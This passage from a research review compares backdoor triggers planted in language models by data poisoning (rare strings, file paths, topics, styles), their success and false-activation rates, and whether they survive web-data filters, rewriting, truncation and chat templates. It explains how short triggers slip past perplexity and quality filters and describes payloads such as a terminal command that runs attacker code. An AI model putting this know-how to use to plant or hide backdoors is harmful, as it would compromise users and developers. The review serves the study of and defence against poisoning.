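The model had evidently learned to recognize the combination of languages rather than particular words. This is easier than learning an abstract concept, because Chinese characters and common German words such as "und" identify the language almost immediately. For two of the three tasks, the clean training examples also included passages written entirely in Chinese, English or German, which trained the model not to treat a single language as the trigger.

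### Triggers that a model has to infer

Some conditions cannot be identified from the text alone. For example, a backdoor might be meant to activate when a prompt mentions an event that took place after the model's training data ended. To detect this, the model would have to recall the event's date and compare it with the end of its training data, or recognize that the event was missing from that data.

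*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) suggests that models don't readily infer the year from the mention of an event. The study measured whether four models used the past, present or future tense to continue sentences about events between 2010 and 2028, such as the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. When a sentence stated the year, the models shifted from the past tense toward the present and future for later years. When it mentioned only an event, they showed no clear shift and mostly used the past tense, even for future events.

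A backdoor meant to trigger on future events could therefore depend on year numbers, which are lexical cues. But the choice of tense is an indirect measure, and the study didn't train any backdoors. Fine-tuning might teach a model to use knowledge about dates that it doesn't show when it completes a sentence.

Even if every model made the inference perfectly, different prompts would meet the same trigger condition in models whose training data end at different times. If one model's training data end in 2024 and another's in 2026, an event from 2025 is in the future for the first model and in the past for the second.

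### What the test says about each study

The table applies the test to each study. "Not tested" means that the experiments did not include such prompts.

| Trigger and study | Model families | No-keyword prompts | Keyword-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three topics (Yan and colleagues) | Llama; GPT-3.5 for Biden only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Python code (Yan and colleagues) | Llama | Possibly a partial pass | Not tested |
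| The same three topics (Das and colleagues) | Llama 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| A public figure (Min and colleagues) | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen | Not tested | Not tested |
| Biblical style (Zheng and colleagues, after Qi and colleagues) | Llama 3, Qwen2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Biblical style (*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*) | LLaMA, Phi, DeepSeek, GPT | Main result does not separate style from vocabulary | Main result does not separate style from vocabulary |
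| Order of languages (Zheng and colleagues) | Llama 3, Qwen2 | Closest equivalent passed, in Llama 3 only | Closest equivalent passed, in Llama 3 only |

The triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) are lexical, although the paper calls them semantic. It defines each trigger as a set of one to five keywords that must all appear in a query, in any order. Such a trigger is supposed to respond to the words whatever they mean, and to ignore a query that expresses the same idea in other words.

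So no study in the table shows that two model families learned the same topic or person as a trigger independently of the name. If the models of Min and colleagues rely on the name, how a tokenizer splits it could still affect the backdoor.

### The cost of a broad trigger

A trigger that covers many wordings can also activate on prompts just outside it. Yan and colleagues tested for this by asking their backdoored models about nine other subjects for each topic. The table shows the subject most similar to each topic according to a model that compares meanings.

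| Topic of the backdoor | Increase in negative answers on the topic | Most similar subject | Increase on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 44.5 points | Kamala Harris | 1.5 points |
| OpenAI | 66.0 points | DeepMind | 5.3 points |
| Abortion | 22.0 points | Euthanasia | 2.9 points |

The backdoors had very little effect on answers about similar subjects. With about 200 questions per subject, the increase for DeepMind amounts to roughly ten answers, and chance alone could easily produce changes of two or three points. False activation has to be judged against a clean model's answers. The Biden model was negative in 36.0% of its answers about Donald Trump, but the clean model was negative in 35.5%.

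These near misses have their own names, so a model that detected only the word "OpenAI" would do well on them. Harder cases would be a question about artificial intelligence companies in general, or a policy question that mentions Biden only in passing.

If a trigger is rare, most activations can be false even when the false activation rate is low. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is in biblical style, and a backdoor has the limiting rates reported in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, 97% activation with the trigger and 2.5% without it. In 1,000 prompts, the payload would appear about once because of the style and about 25 times without it. About 96% of activations would therefore be false, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

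Zheng and colleagues may have seen a more severe form of this problem. When they trained the smallest Qwen2 model with biblical style as the trigger, its accuracy on ordinary film reviews was 59%, compared with 96% without a backdoor. The model may have given the attacker's label to many ordinary reviews, but Zheng and colleagues suspect that unusual sentences in the poisoned data interfered with the training of a small model. A rare-word trigger also lowered this model's accuracy, to 79%, so the breadth of the style can't be the only cause.

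Broad topics also occur in clean data, and Yan and colleagues measured how much this weakens a backdoor. They kept the poisoned examples at 0.5% of the training data and added clean examples on the same topic. The table compares their results with the dilution estimate n/(n + m). Each figure is a percentage of the success rate with the least clean data tested.

| Clean examples on the topic | Dilution estimate | Biden | Python |
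|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% of the data | 67% | 65% | 58% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.75% | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| 1% | 33% | 29% | 4% |

The Biden results closely match the estimate. The Python backdoor weakens much faster once clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, perhaps because its payload is one fixed line of code. A model that mostly outputs the likelier continuation would stop producing that line fairly abruptly.

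The boundaries of a concept may also differ between models. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models rate how similar various times are to the present. The models gave similar ratings for times within 50 years. Beyond that, Qwen3-30B consistently treated distant times as unrelated to the present, while the ratings of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini fluctuated. If "the distant past" were a trigger, these three models might respond alike to clear cases but not to others.

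The extent of agreement is also unknown for the public figure in Min and colleagues' experiment, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 test questions all four models answered negatively. The number could be anywhere from 19 (100 − 12 − 19 − 23 − 27) to 73 (100 − 27).

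## Direct comparisons of trigger types

The rare strings and topics in the last two sections were triggers in different models, with different payloads and amounts of poison, so their success rates can't show which kind of trigger works better. Three studies from 2026 remove some of these differences by planting two kinds of trigger in copies of the same model.

### A company's file paths and a rare string

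Only Hu and colleagues' comparison, of the three, begins with pretraining. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch in three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% of the tokens coming from poisoned documents. They then used three more stages of training, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that write terminal commands. The models learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning on terminal tasks with checkable answers.

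One group of models had a rare string as its trigger, the ten halfwidth full stops from the OLMo experiments, and the other had an ordinary string, a file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. The payload in both groups was a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's computer. The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 requests, with 32 answers per request. They counted a request as a success if at least one answer contained the payload, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The table gives the average of three training runs with different random seeds, with the lowest and highest runs in parentheses.

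| Model size | Path, 32 attempts | Rare string, 32 attempts | Path, one attempt | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 50.9% | 1.8% |

In the two larger sizes, every run with the path had a higher success rate than any run with the rare string. In the smallest size, the ranges overlap. Because results differ so much between seeds, comparisons based on one run per trigger may be unreliable. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, for example, compares fixed strings, writing styles and sentence structures, but reports only one run of each experiment.

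Clean training after pretraining removed neither backdoor. At 4B, the path trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the first of the three stages and 92.7% after the last, while the rare string's rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Before these stages, the path trigger had averaged 30.2%, with one run at 1.3% and another at 85.0%. The researchers attribute this to the models not having learned the chat format used in the tests. Testing only the pretrained model could therefore have missed a backdoor that was easy to detect later.

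### Unseen paths and false activations

All the paths in these tests were new to the models. To see whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the test with paths from the poisoned documents. After the first clean training stage, the 4B models had a success rate of 92.0% on unseen paths and 92.2% on familiar ones, so they had not simply memorized whole paths.

However, every path still contained Anthropic's name, so the models may have responded to the name in a path, to the name anywhere, or to something else the paths shared. Testing a path with another company's name, or a request that mentions Anthropic without a path, would help separate these possibilities, but the paper reports neither test.

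The false activation rate was 0.0% on 300 ordinary terminal requests for both triggers and all three model sizes, at every stage after pretraining. With the rare string removed from its own test requests, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. Models trained without poison never produced the payload, even when a trigger was present, so the poisoned documents were the cause.

The paper doesn't report a matching figure for the path, such as the success rate on the same requests without it. Some of the 92.7% could therefore come from requests the poisoned model would have responded to anyway.

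### Why the gap may not come from the trigger

Hu and colleagues call ordinary-string triggers the more dangerous kind, partly because a user can supply the ordinary string, a path, without any help from the attacker. The rare string works only if someone puts it where the agent will read it. This difference would matter even if both triggers had the same success rate. The path had the higher success rate, but the two triggers came in different kinds of requests, so this doesn't establish that natural text makes a stronger trigger.

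The path appeared in the user's request, which asked the agent to set something up, such as a group of servers. People often set up software by downloading and running a script, so the payload resembled a normal answer. The rare string appeared mostly in unrelated context, such as a chat message or part of a log, attached to a task like checking when files had last changed. For the rare string, the researchers excluded tasks that asked the agent to download or install anything, because such requests might trigger the backdoor by themselves. This made the test stricter, but the payload was an odd answer to all the remaining tasks.

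To check the effect of the unrelated context, they inserted the rare string alone at a random point in the same tasks. The success rate at 4B was 12.5%, compared with 10.5% with the context. At 1.7B it was 4.8% compared with 4.0%, and at 0.6B it was 1.3% compared with 2.1%. The context therefore did not explain the rare string's low success rate. However, the tasks had not changed, and two of the four combinations of trigger and request are missing.

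| Success over 32 attempts at 4B | Setup request | Other terminal task |
|---|---|---|
| Path with the company's name | 92.7% | Not reported |
| Rare string | Not reported | 10.5% in unrelated context, 12.5% alone |
| No trigger | Not reported | At most 1.0% |

The kind of request could explain all of the gap between the two triggers or only a small part of it. In single attempts at 4B, the odds of the payload were 0.509/0.491 = 1.04 with the path and 0.018/0.982 = 0.018 with the rare string, about 57 times lower. If both triggers multiply the odds of the payload by the same amount, this gap would arise if the odds of downloading and running a script were already 57 times higher for a setup request than for the other tasks. That is plausible, since such commands are common in installation instructions and rarely answer a question about file dates. The clean models never produced the attacker's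 exact command, but the paper doesn't report how often they produced harmless commands of the same type.

The rare string's results also suggest that its success depended on the request. In the 4B run with the highest success rate, the payload appeared in 4.0% of single answers, and at least once in 32 attempts for 20.0% of the requests. If every request had the same 4.0% chance per answer, the payload would have appeared at least once for 1 − 0.96^32, or about 73%, of the requests. The model must have produced the payload fairly often for a minority of requests and almost never for the rest, although all of them contained the string.

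The trigger's position is a less likely explanation. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested triggers at the beginning, middle and end of harmful requests in backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that position had very little effect. However, other trigger words also set off these backdoors, so the models may not have been responding to the intended trigger.

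Other differences between the two triggers could have contributed. The poisoned documents contained many different paths but always the same ten full stops, and this variety may have helped the models apply the path trigger to new requests. An agent also has to read a path to carry out a task, whereas it can ignore a string of full stops.

Dilution and normalization, both covered in the earlier discussion of tokenization, are unlikely causes. Dilution would favor the rare string, because a company's name occurs more often in clean text. Normalization probably did not erase the string, since Qwen3's tokenizer keeps halfwidth full stops distinct.

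### Fewer poisoned documents

The path's advantage does not appear in the runs with much less poison. Hu and colleagues trained each additional model once, on 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens depending on its size. With 250 poisoned documents, neither trigger produced the payload after the final stage in any model tested. With 2,500, the rates in the smallest model were 0.1% for the rare string and 0.0% for the path. A real difference would not be visible when both rates are this close to zero, so these results don't show that the triggers are equally strong.

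Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that makes models output gibberish, but their documents were about eight times as long, and they did not turn the models into agents before testing.

The researchers did not test the path with 50,000 poisoned documents. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a 20.8% success rate in a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens. The 1.7B models in the main experiment averaged only 4.0%, although they had received about ten times as many poisoned documents. The smaller amount of clean text may have helped, but chance could also explain the difference because there was only one run.

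### What the path trigger leaves open

Although the path is familiar text, it is still a string. A model with a concept-level trigger of the kind Min and colleagues describe would recognize one of the company's computers from other clues, even if no path named the company. Hu and colleagues say they did not test triggers that require a model to combine pieces of information instead of matching a string, and they leave open whether such triggers would last as well through later training.

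The experiment also provides no evidence about tokenizers, because all the models used the same one, with a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens.

### Topics and everyday words in Llama 2

Besides the topic backdoors described in the previous section, Das and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by particular words. With both kinds of trigger, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A question about the topic was meant to be enough to activate the semantic triggers. For the lexical triggers, which the paper calls syntactic, the question also had to contain one or more chosen words. They tried twelve everyday words, including "truck" and "honestly", and averaged the results.

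Backdoors triggered by a topic were expected to be harder to remove than those triggered by a word, for two reasons. A trigger word might influence the output so strongly that a defense could isolate it, while the evidence for a topic is spread over the whole prompt. Learning a trigger word might also change only a few weights, which a defense could restore without damaging the model's other abilities.

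They tested both predictions with two defenses. CROW trains the suspect model further to make its internal activity more consistent from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with a clean model's during generation, and replaces tokens whose probability is much higher in the suspect model.

The table shows the results for negative bias, averaged over the three topics and four poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. The clean model scored 0.13 on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the previous section. The last column gives MMLU accuracy after CROW. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the clean model scored 46% on it.

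| Method and trigger | Before defense | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack: several words together | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% |
| EmbedX: any of several words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection: topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning: topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% |
| Preference training: topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% |

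Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective for negative bias. But the largest difference may have little to do with the trigger, because GPT-4 wrote the biased answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, while Llama 2 wrote them for the other four methods. When the topic backdoor used Llama 2's own answers and ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 0.21, no better than the lexical ones. The averages in Llama 2 13B were also nearly equal, at 0.22 for the Composite Backdoor Attack and 0.21 for ordinary fine-tuning on a topic.

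Preference training, in which a model learns to favor one answer over another, gave a topic backdoor a higher score than the lexical ones, but it also damaged the model. The highest negativity score before any defense, 0.61 for Joe Biden, came from a model whose MMLU accuracy had fallen to 21%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so this model's answers may have become worse in general.

Neither kind of trigger produced much positive bias. The best score, 0.10, was only 0.03 below the clean model's. The researchers found answers about these topics were already quite positive before poisoning, which left little room to make them more positive. They report a slight advantage for lexical triggers over the topic methods other than Virtual Prompt Injection, but the differences are too small to support a general conclusion.

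The evidence for the first prediction about removal also comes from one method, CROW. It had almost no effect on Virtual Prompt Injection, but it brought the other two topic backdoors close to the clean model's score, and it removed less of the EmbedX backdoor. CleanGen reduced all five backdoors to almost the same level. If topic backdoors were harder to remove because the evidence for a topic is spread over the prompt, all three should have resisted CROW, but only Virtual Prompt Injection did.

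The second prediction was more accurate. CROW lowered MMLU accuracy by 4 and 5 percentage points in the models with lexical backdoors, and by 6 to 11 points in those with topic backdoors. Virtual Prompt Injection again had the smallest drop among the topic backdoors, only one point more than the lexical backdoor EmbedX.

The paper reports no false activation rates for either kind of trigger. The lexical backdoors were trained and tested on questions about the same topics, so a model could have learned to respond to the topic and ignore the added word. At a poisoning rate of 100%, the training data contained no clean examples, so a model could have become negative about everything. The earlier question about keywords also remains open for the topic backdoors, since a model may have responded to a name such as "OpenAI" instead of the subject.

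### Comments and code changes in a programming model

A July 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, compares triggers in CodeGen, a small model (350 million parameters) for writing Python code. It reports training 61 versions using LoRA adapters, but its detailed list accounts for only 51, one of them unpoisoned. The payloads were lines of malicious code.

The preprint calls three of its triggers semantic and five syntactic, but these labels don't match the terms used here. The three "semantic" triggers are short comments in the code, such as a note that someone has reviewed it. Each is a fixed string and therefore lexical. The five "syntactic" triggers are changes to the code, and four of these also add a fixed name, prefix or statement. Only the fifth, which replaces a number with an equivalent sum, is a pattern that many strings can express. The experiment therefore mostly compares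 lexical triggers in two forms, comments and code changes.

| Result with 5% of the examples poisoned | Comments | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all triggers of one form in one model | 90.7% | 31.0% |
| Attack success rate, one trigger per model | 88.5–95.0% | 40.0–66.5% |
| False activation rate, all triggers of one form in one model | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| Adapter parts reset to remove the backdoors | 10 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

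The comment triggers had higher success rates and fewer false activations than the code changes, and they were harder to remove. But the models with several triggers were trained on either three comments or five code changes with the same total number of poisoned examples, so each comment had more examples. Some code changes also could be made in only part of the data. A number could be changed in just 17% of the functions, while a comment can go into almost any function. The results for models with one trigger each suggest that these differences explain some but not all of the gap.

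The researchers also tested whether a model trained on one code change would respond to the others. For four of the five models, the payload appeared on 35% to 55% of inputs with a change the model had never seen. The researchers conclude that these models had learned to react to unusual code in general. This would be the same problem that Sumit and colleagues found with stray pairs of letters. However, the preprint gives no false activation rate for these models, so they may also have produced the payload in many ordinary programs. The fifth model's success rate on its own trigger is reported inconsistently, as 55.5% in one part of the preprint and 5% in another.

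A further test used paraphrases of the comments. Models trained on a single comment without paraphrases responded to the original wording 88.5% to 95.0% of the time, but to a full sentence with the same meaning 14.5% to 22.0%. The preprint calls this partial semantic generalization. But the sentences repeat important words from the comments, such as "security" and "audit", so the models may have recognized words instead of meaning.

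In models trained on all three comments, the response rate to paraphrases rose from 7.7% with 1% of the examples poisoned to 33.5% with 20% poisoned. The false activation rate in comparable models also rose, from 0.5% to 16.5%. The difference between the two rates was about 7 points at the lowest poisoning rate and between 14 and 17 points at the three higher ones, where it did not rise steadily. Much of the apparent improvement in recognizing paraphrases may therefore have been a general tendency to produce the payload more often.

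### How the comparisons line up

Each study used only one tokenizer, so none can show whether changing the tokenizer would weaken one kind of trigger more than another. The table lists the results by what each study measured.

| Study and comparison | Measure | Which did better | What was not equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: company path or rare string | Success with 0.1% poison | Path | Kind of request, place in the prompt, variety of the trigger |
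| | Success with 2,500 documents or fewer | Neither, both near zero | The same, with one run per result |
| | False activation | Unclear, 0.0% for both on ordinary requests | No path-free version of the setup requests |
| Das and colleagues: topic or everyday words | Negative bias | Topic on average, but a tie with ordinary fine-tuning | Author of the biased answers, training method |
| | Positive bias | Neither by a clear margin | The same |
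| | Resistance to removal | Mixed with CROW, neither with CleanGen | The same, and strength of the backdoor before removal |
| | False activation | Not measured | |
| Code-model preprint: fixed comments or code changes | Success and false activation | Comments | Examples per trigger, share of functions each trigger fitted |
| | Resistance to removal | Comments | The same, and strength of the backdoor before removal |

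## Measurements of what survives data filters and input processing

In the experiments so far, researchers put poisoned documents and triggers directly into the training data and the prompt, respectively. Hu and colleagues, for example, assume that the poisoned documents reach the corpus, so their comparison of a file path with a rare string leaves out the effect of filtering. In practice, web pages go through several stages of selection before a model trains on them, and deployed systems often shorten or rewrite prompts before the model receives them. Any of these steps can remove a trigger, and the steps vary between developers.

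### What each stage of curation examines

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on the third generation of its OLMo models, describes how the institute selected its training data. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 9.7 billion, just under 4%, as the pool for its training corpus, Dolma 3. The table lists the main stages of selection, which other developers also use, though not always in this order.

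| Stage | What it examines | Effect of a short rare string | Effect of a natural passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | HTML tags and page layout | Usually stays or goes with the text around it | The same |
| Rule-based filters | Length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases | May add to the count of symbols or repeated characters | Usually within normal limits |
| Language identification | Letters and words typical of each language | Slight, unless the page is very short | Strong if the passage is long and in another language |
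| Deduplication | Text that occurs more than once | Usually too short to count as a duplicate | Counts if the same long passage is on many pages |
| Quality scoring | Resemblance to examples of wanted text | Small on a long page | Depends on its style and its share of the page |

None of these stages tests for a link between a trigger and a payload. They process both together, and the payload is often much longer. Several hundred tokens of gibberish would affect a page's symbol count and quality score far more than one rare word would.

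Text extraction can remove one lexical trigger and keep another. The "SUDO" trigger from the pretraining experiments is written in angle brackets, which HTML uses to mark tags, so an extractor may discard it as part of the page's code. An invented Latin-looking word would not be discarded for this reason.

### The same web page in different corpora

Developers also use different extractors. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common ones on the same web pages and then applied the same filters to each version. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. If 250 poisoned pages survived in at least one version and followed this pattern, about 153 of them would reach just one of three developers who differed only in their extractor. This loss does not depend on the tokenizer, and it affects lexical and semantic triggers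 alike.

The differences were larger for tables. The extractor jusText usually removed them, while resiliparse separated the cells with spaces and trafilatura tried to convert the tables into Markdown. A trigger inside a table could therefore be missing from one corpus and have different neighboring characters in the other two. Those characters can change how a tokenizer splits the trigger, so extraction can affect a lexical trigger even when its string survives.

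Language filters vary too. *CuraWeb* (2026) keeps a page if a classifier is more than 50% confident that it is in English, whereas the Dolma 3 filters require more than 65%. *CORTEX* (2026) checks the language twice and then uses a quality score that also marks down text outside the target language. These filters matter most for triggers or payloads that involve several languages. The French replies in Gaperon's poisoned samples suited a French and English corpus, but a developer who wanted only English might have removed many of them.

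Deduplication reduces exact copies of a document to one, whatever kind of trigger they contain. In Dolma 3, this step removed 67% of the documents that had passed the earlier filters. A second step removed near-copies, and a third removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one occurrence of each. Ten halfwidth full stops are only 30 bytes, so the third step would not detect the string as a repeat, even if many documents shared it.

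Some developers filter pages differently by subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes English and STEM pages below a quality threshold but applies no quality classifier to math pages. On code pages, some rules apply only when the quality score is also low. A single pipeline could therefore apply different filters to an ordinary-string trigger that occurs in technical text, such as a file path, than to a political topic used as a trigger.

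The developer's data mixture changes the counts again after filtering. In Dolma 3, web text from Common Crawl shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the final mixture, while code grew from 137 billion to 409 billion because the mixture repeated much of it. The number of poisoned documents that pass the filters may therefore differ from the number used in training.

### What quality filters leave in

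*FLUX* (2026) notes that rules alone cannot remove text with little meaningful content, so developers typically need a trained classifier. Such a classifier measures how closely a page resembles its training examples, so a false statement in the right style can get a high score. For Dolma 3, the examples of good text were mainly questions with answers and chatbot conversations, and the examples of bad text came from a large sample of web pages.

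Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested data filtering on output from a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to programs that collect AI training data. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the service's code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for selecting code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The result suggests that this kind of filtering mostly checks form and would miss a harmful payload in normal-looking code, although the samples tested were not backdoors.

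They also compared documents from published poisoning attacks with clean versions of the same documents, which comes closer to isolating the effect of a trigger. A rare-word trigger lowered the pass rate by 3.4 percentage points when they applied filters one at a time, entirely because of a perplexity filter. The trigger made no difference in three complete text pipelines. These results cover only one kind of lexical trigger, and filters might remove a run of unusual symbols more often.

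A perplexity filter can overlook a short string because it averages over the whole page. Suppose a language model gives each of 995 ordinary tokens a probability of 5% and each of five trigger tokens a probability of one in a million. The perplexity of the page is then

exp[(995 × ln 20 + 5 × ln 1,000,000) / 1,000] ≈ 21,

compared with 20 without the trigger. In a passage of only 50 tokens, the same five tokens would raise it from 20 to 59. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports a similar problem in systems that look up documents to answer a question. Scoring whole texts was ineffective at finding poisoned ones, so its method compares the perplexity of separate chunks. A topic expressed in normal prose would give neither method much to detect.

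Filters can more easily detect a document when all of it is unnatural. A quality classifier rated all the optimized texts from *Winter Soldier* as low quality. Those texts consist of hundreds of tokens that a computer selected for their effect on a model, so they look odd throughout. A rare word has only a small effect on filtering because it leaves most of a document unchanged.

### Test comments in the Dolma 3 filters

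Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed planted text through most of a real pipeline. They replaced the comments in stored copies of web pages with test text and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 tools, without posting anything on live websites. The test comments were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% of them remained after text extraction. The pages then had to pass three groups of filters.

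| Filter group | Share of the remaining pages that passed |
|---|---|
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Quality filters | 47.1% |
| All three together | 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5% |

With the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant and conclude that the test text had little effect on whether a page passed. They also deduplicated whole documents, which made no difference.

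Most of the test comments lost at this stage were probably on pages that the filters would have removed even without the comments. The filters keep or discard whole pages, and a comment of 37.5 words is only 5% of a 750-word page. The rule-based and language filters together kept 11.6% of the test pages, not far from the 15.4% of all crawled documents that similar filters kept when the Allen Institute built Dolma 3.

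The experiment tested only ordinary question-and-answer prose and did not compare trigger forms, so the 5.5% is not a survival rate for semantic triggers and is not comparable with figures for rare strings. The format may also have raised the survival rate slightly, because the quality classifier had learned from similar text. To compare trigger forms, an experimenter would need to insert different triggers into the same pages, keep the payload and length constant, and count how many versions of each page survive. The comparison of rare-word documents with clean versions does part of this, but there is no equivalent comparison for triggers based on topic or style.

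The measurements also come from a single pipeline. A pipeline with stricter rules for short or informal pages could remove nearly all the comments, and one whose extractor strips comments would remove them before filtering began.

Text that passes the filters may still have little lasting effect. Graf and colleagues separately trained models on text that favored one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favored company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Chat fine-tuning reduced the gap from 19 to 2.6 percentage points. The text expressed a general preference without a separate trigger, so backdoors may not weaken in the same way.

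### When a developer rewrites the data

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to improve the writing. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages with planted text, 65.3% of the pages kept a planted claim, but only 6.7% kept a rare trigger string and 1.2% kept a payload of random characters.

This is the clearest measured difference between how well unnatural strings and meaning survive a data pipeline, although the claims were not triggers. It suggests that a poisoned page with a lexical trigger could teach the backdoor to one developer's model but not to the model of another developer who rewrites the page. The rewritten page might still contain the payload, and the model could then learn the behavior without the trigger. A topic would probably survive rewriting better than a rare string, but a writing style might not, since rewriting is often meant to change the style.

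### What happens to a trigger in the prompt

A model that has learned a backdoor responds only if the trigger reaches it. Chat systems often process a conversation in several steps before the model receives it:

- A memory policy keeps recent messages and drops older ones, or replaces them with a summary.
- A chat template adds markers that show who wrote each message.
- Truncation cuts the text if it exceeds a token limit.
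- The tokenizer normalizes the text, if it is set up to do so, and splits it into tokens.

A test published in 2026 used 916,200 trials to measure how often marker strings are lost during data filtering and input processing. The experimenter planted harmless markers in conversations and long documents and prepared the text for four small models, Qwen3-0.6B, Pythia-1B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models did not produce any answers, and the test only checked whether the marker was still present after each step, including in the final tokens. Half of the trials (458,100) used the same text without a marker, and the test detected no marker in any of them.

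When no policy shortened the text, almost every marker survived, except for some in the output of tools such as a search function. When a policy did shorten the text, whether a marker survived depended heavily on its position.

| How the system shortened the text | Position of the marker | Share of markers that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Kept only the end | Beginning of the prompt, or an old message | 21% |
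| Kept only the end | End of the prompt | 94% |
| Kept only recent messages | Beginning of the prompt | 33% |
| Kept only recent messages | Middle of the prompt | 55% |
| Kept only the beginning | System prompt (the operator's instructions) | 97% |

A policy that kept only the beginning of the input removed nearly all markers in tool output, because the system added that output late. This matters for agents because a rare-string trigger on a web page would reach them through tool output. A path on the user's computer could also arrive that way, but it may be more likely to survive if the user includes it in the request, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

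These percentages don't carry over directly to current products. The test used limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, much smaller than those of most current systems, so it cut text far more often than those systems would in an ordinary chat. Long agent sessions can still exceed a larger limit, and what gets cut would then again depend on its position.

### Whether the form of the trigger matters

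The test used five types of trigger: random strings, phrases of several tokens, natural phrases, Unicode strings, and strings placed so that truncation could cut through them. The published results give arrival rates by policy, position and source of text, but not by trigger type, so they don't show whether a rare string is more likely to arrive than a natural phrase. For simple truncation, there is little reason to expect a large difference between two short strings in the same position, because the cut depends on token count, not meaning.

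Unlike both, a topic can be spread over a whole conversation. In the earlier toy model of a political text, losing half of the 20 political words would lower the payload probability from 99.3% to 50%. Truncation can therefore weaken a semantic trigger gradually, whereas it usually either removes a short lexical trigger or leaves it intact.

Summaries should separate lexical and semantic triggers more sharply. In the test, a summary that copied old messages preserved the exact trigger, one that paraphrased them preserved only the meaning of a natural phrase, and one without any content preserved neither. The similarity score used to detect preserved meaning had 88% precision and 88% recall on a small set of hand-labeled examples. Because no model generated answers, the test doesn't show whether a paraphrase would activate a backdoor. A backdoor that depends on the exact phrase would not activate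 even if the summary kept the phrase's meaning.

Tokenizers can affect whether a trigger survives truncation, because the input limit is counted in tokens. Suppose two systems each keep the last 2,048 tokens of a conversation, but one tokenizer averages four characters per token and the other averages three. The first system keeps about 8,200 characters and the second about 6,100. A trigger 7,000 characters before the end would reach only the first model, even if both models had learned the same backdoor and recognized the trigger equally well.

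Chat templates can also cause differences between model families. Gemma has no separate system role, so its template merges the system prompt with the user's first message. In the test, Gemma's arrival rates were not statistically equivalent to those of the other models. If a policy treats system prompts and user messages differently, an experimenter comparing backdoors in Gemma and Qwen could mistake the template's effect for a difference in how well the models recognize the trigger.

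### What a negative test can show

A test that finds no backdoor is uninformative if the trigger never reached the model. More generally, if d is the share of triggers that arrive, the expected payload rate is

d × attack success rate + (1 − d) × false activation rate,

where the attack success rate counts only triggers that arrived. A model with a 95% success rate and no false activations would show the payload in just 20% of trials if 21% of the triggers arrived. A researcher who looked only at the original prompts might conclude that the backdoor was weak, or that a defense had nearly removed it.

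A clean result is also less reassuring when triggers are lost before they reach the model. If a model shows no payload in 100 independent trials and every trigger arrived, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3%. If only 21 triggers arrived, the bound is about 13%, and if none arrived, the trials can't rule out any success rate.

Defenders can test whether a trigger survives filtering and input processing by recording the final tokens and checking them for the trigger. For a lexical trigger, it also helps to compare its tokens with those seen in training, because an intact string can be split differently. If the trigger is a topic or style, a person or classifier has to judge whether enough of it remains, and errors in that judgment make the test less certain.

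Testing a model directly and testing the complete product can give different results. If a memory policy removes the trigger, the product may be safe from that particular prompt, but the backdoor is still in the model. Another company could use the same model with a longer token limit or a different memory policy, which would let the trigger through.

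## What model internals show about shared triggers

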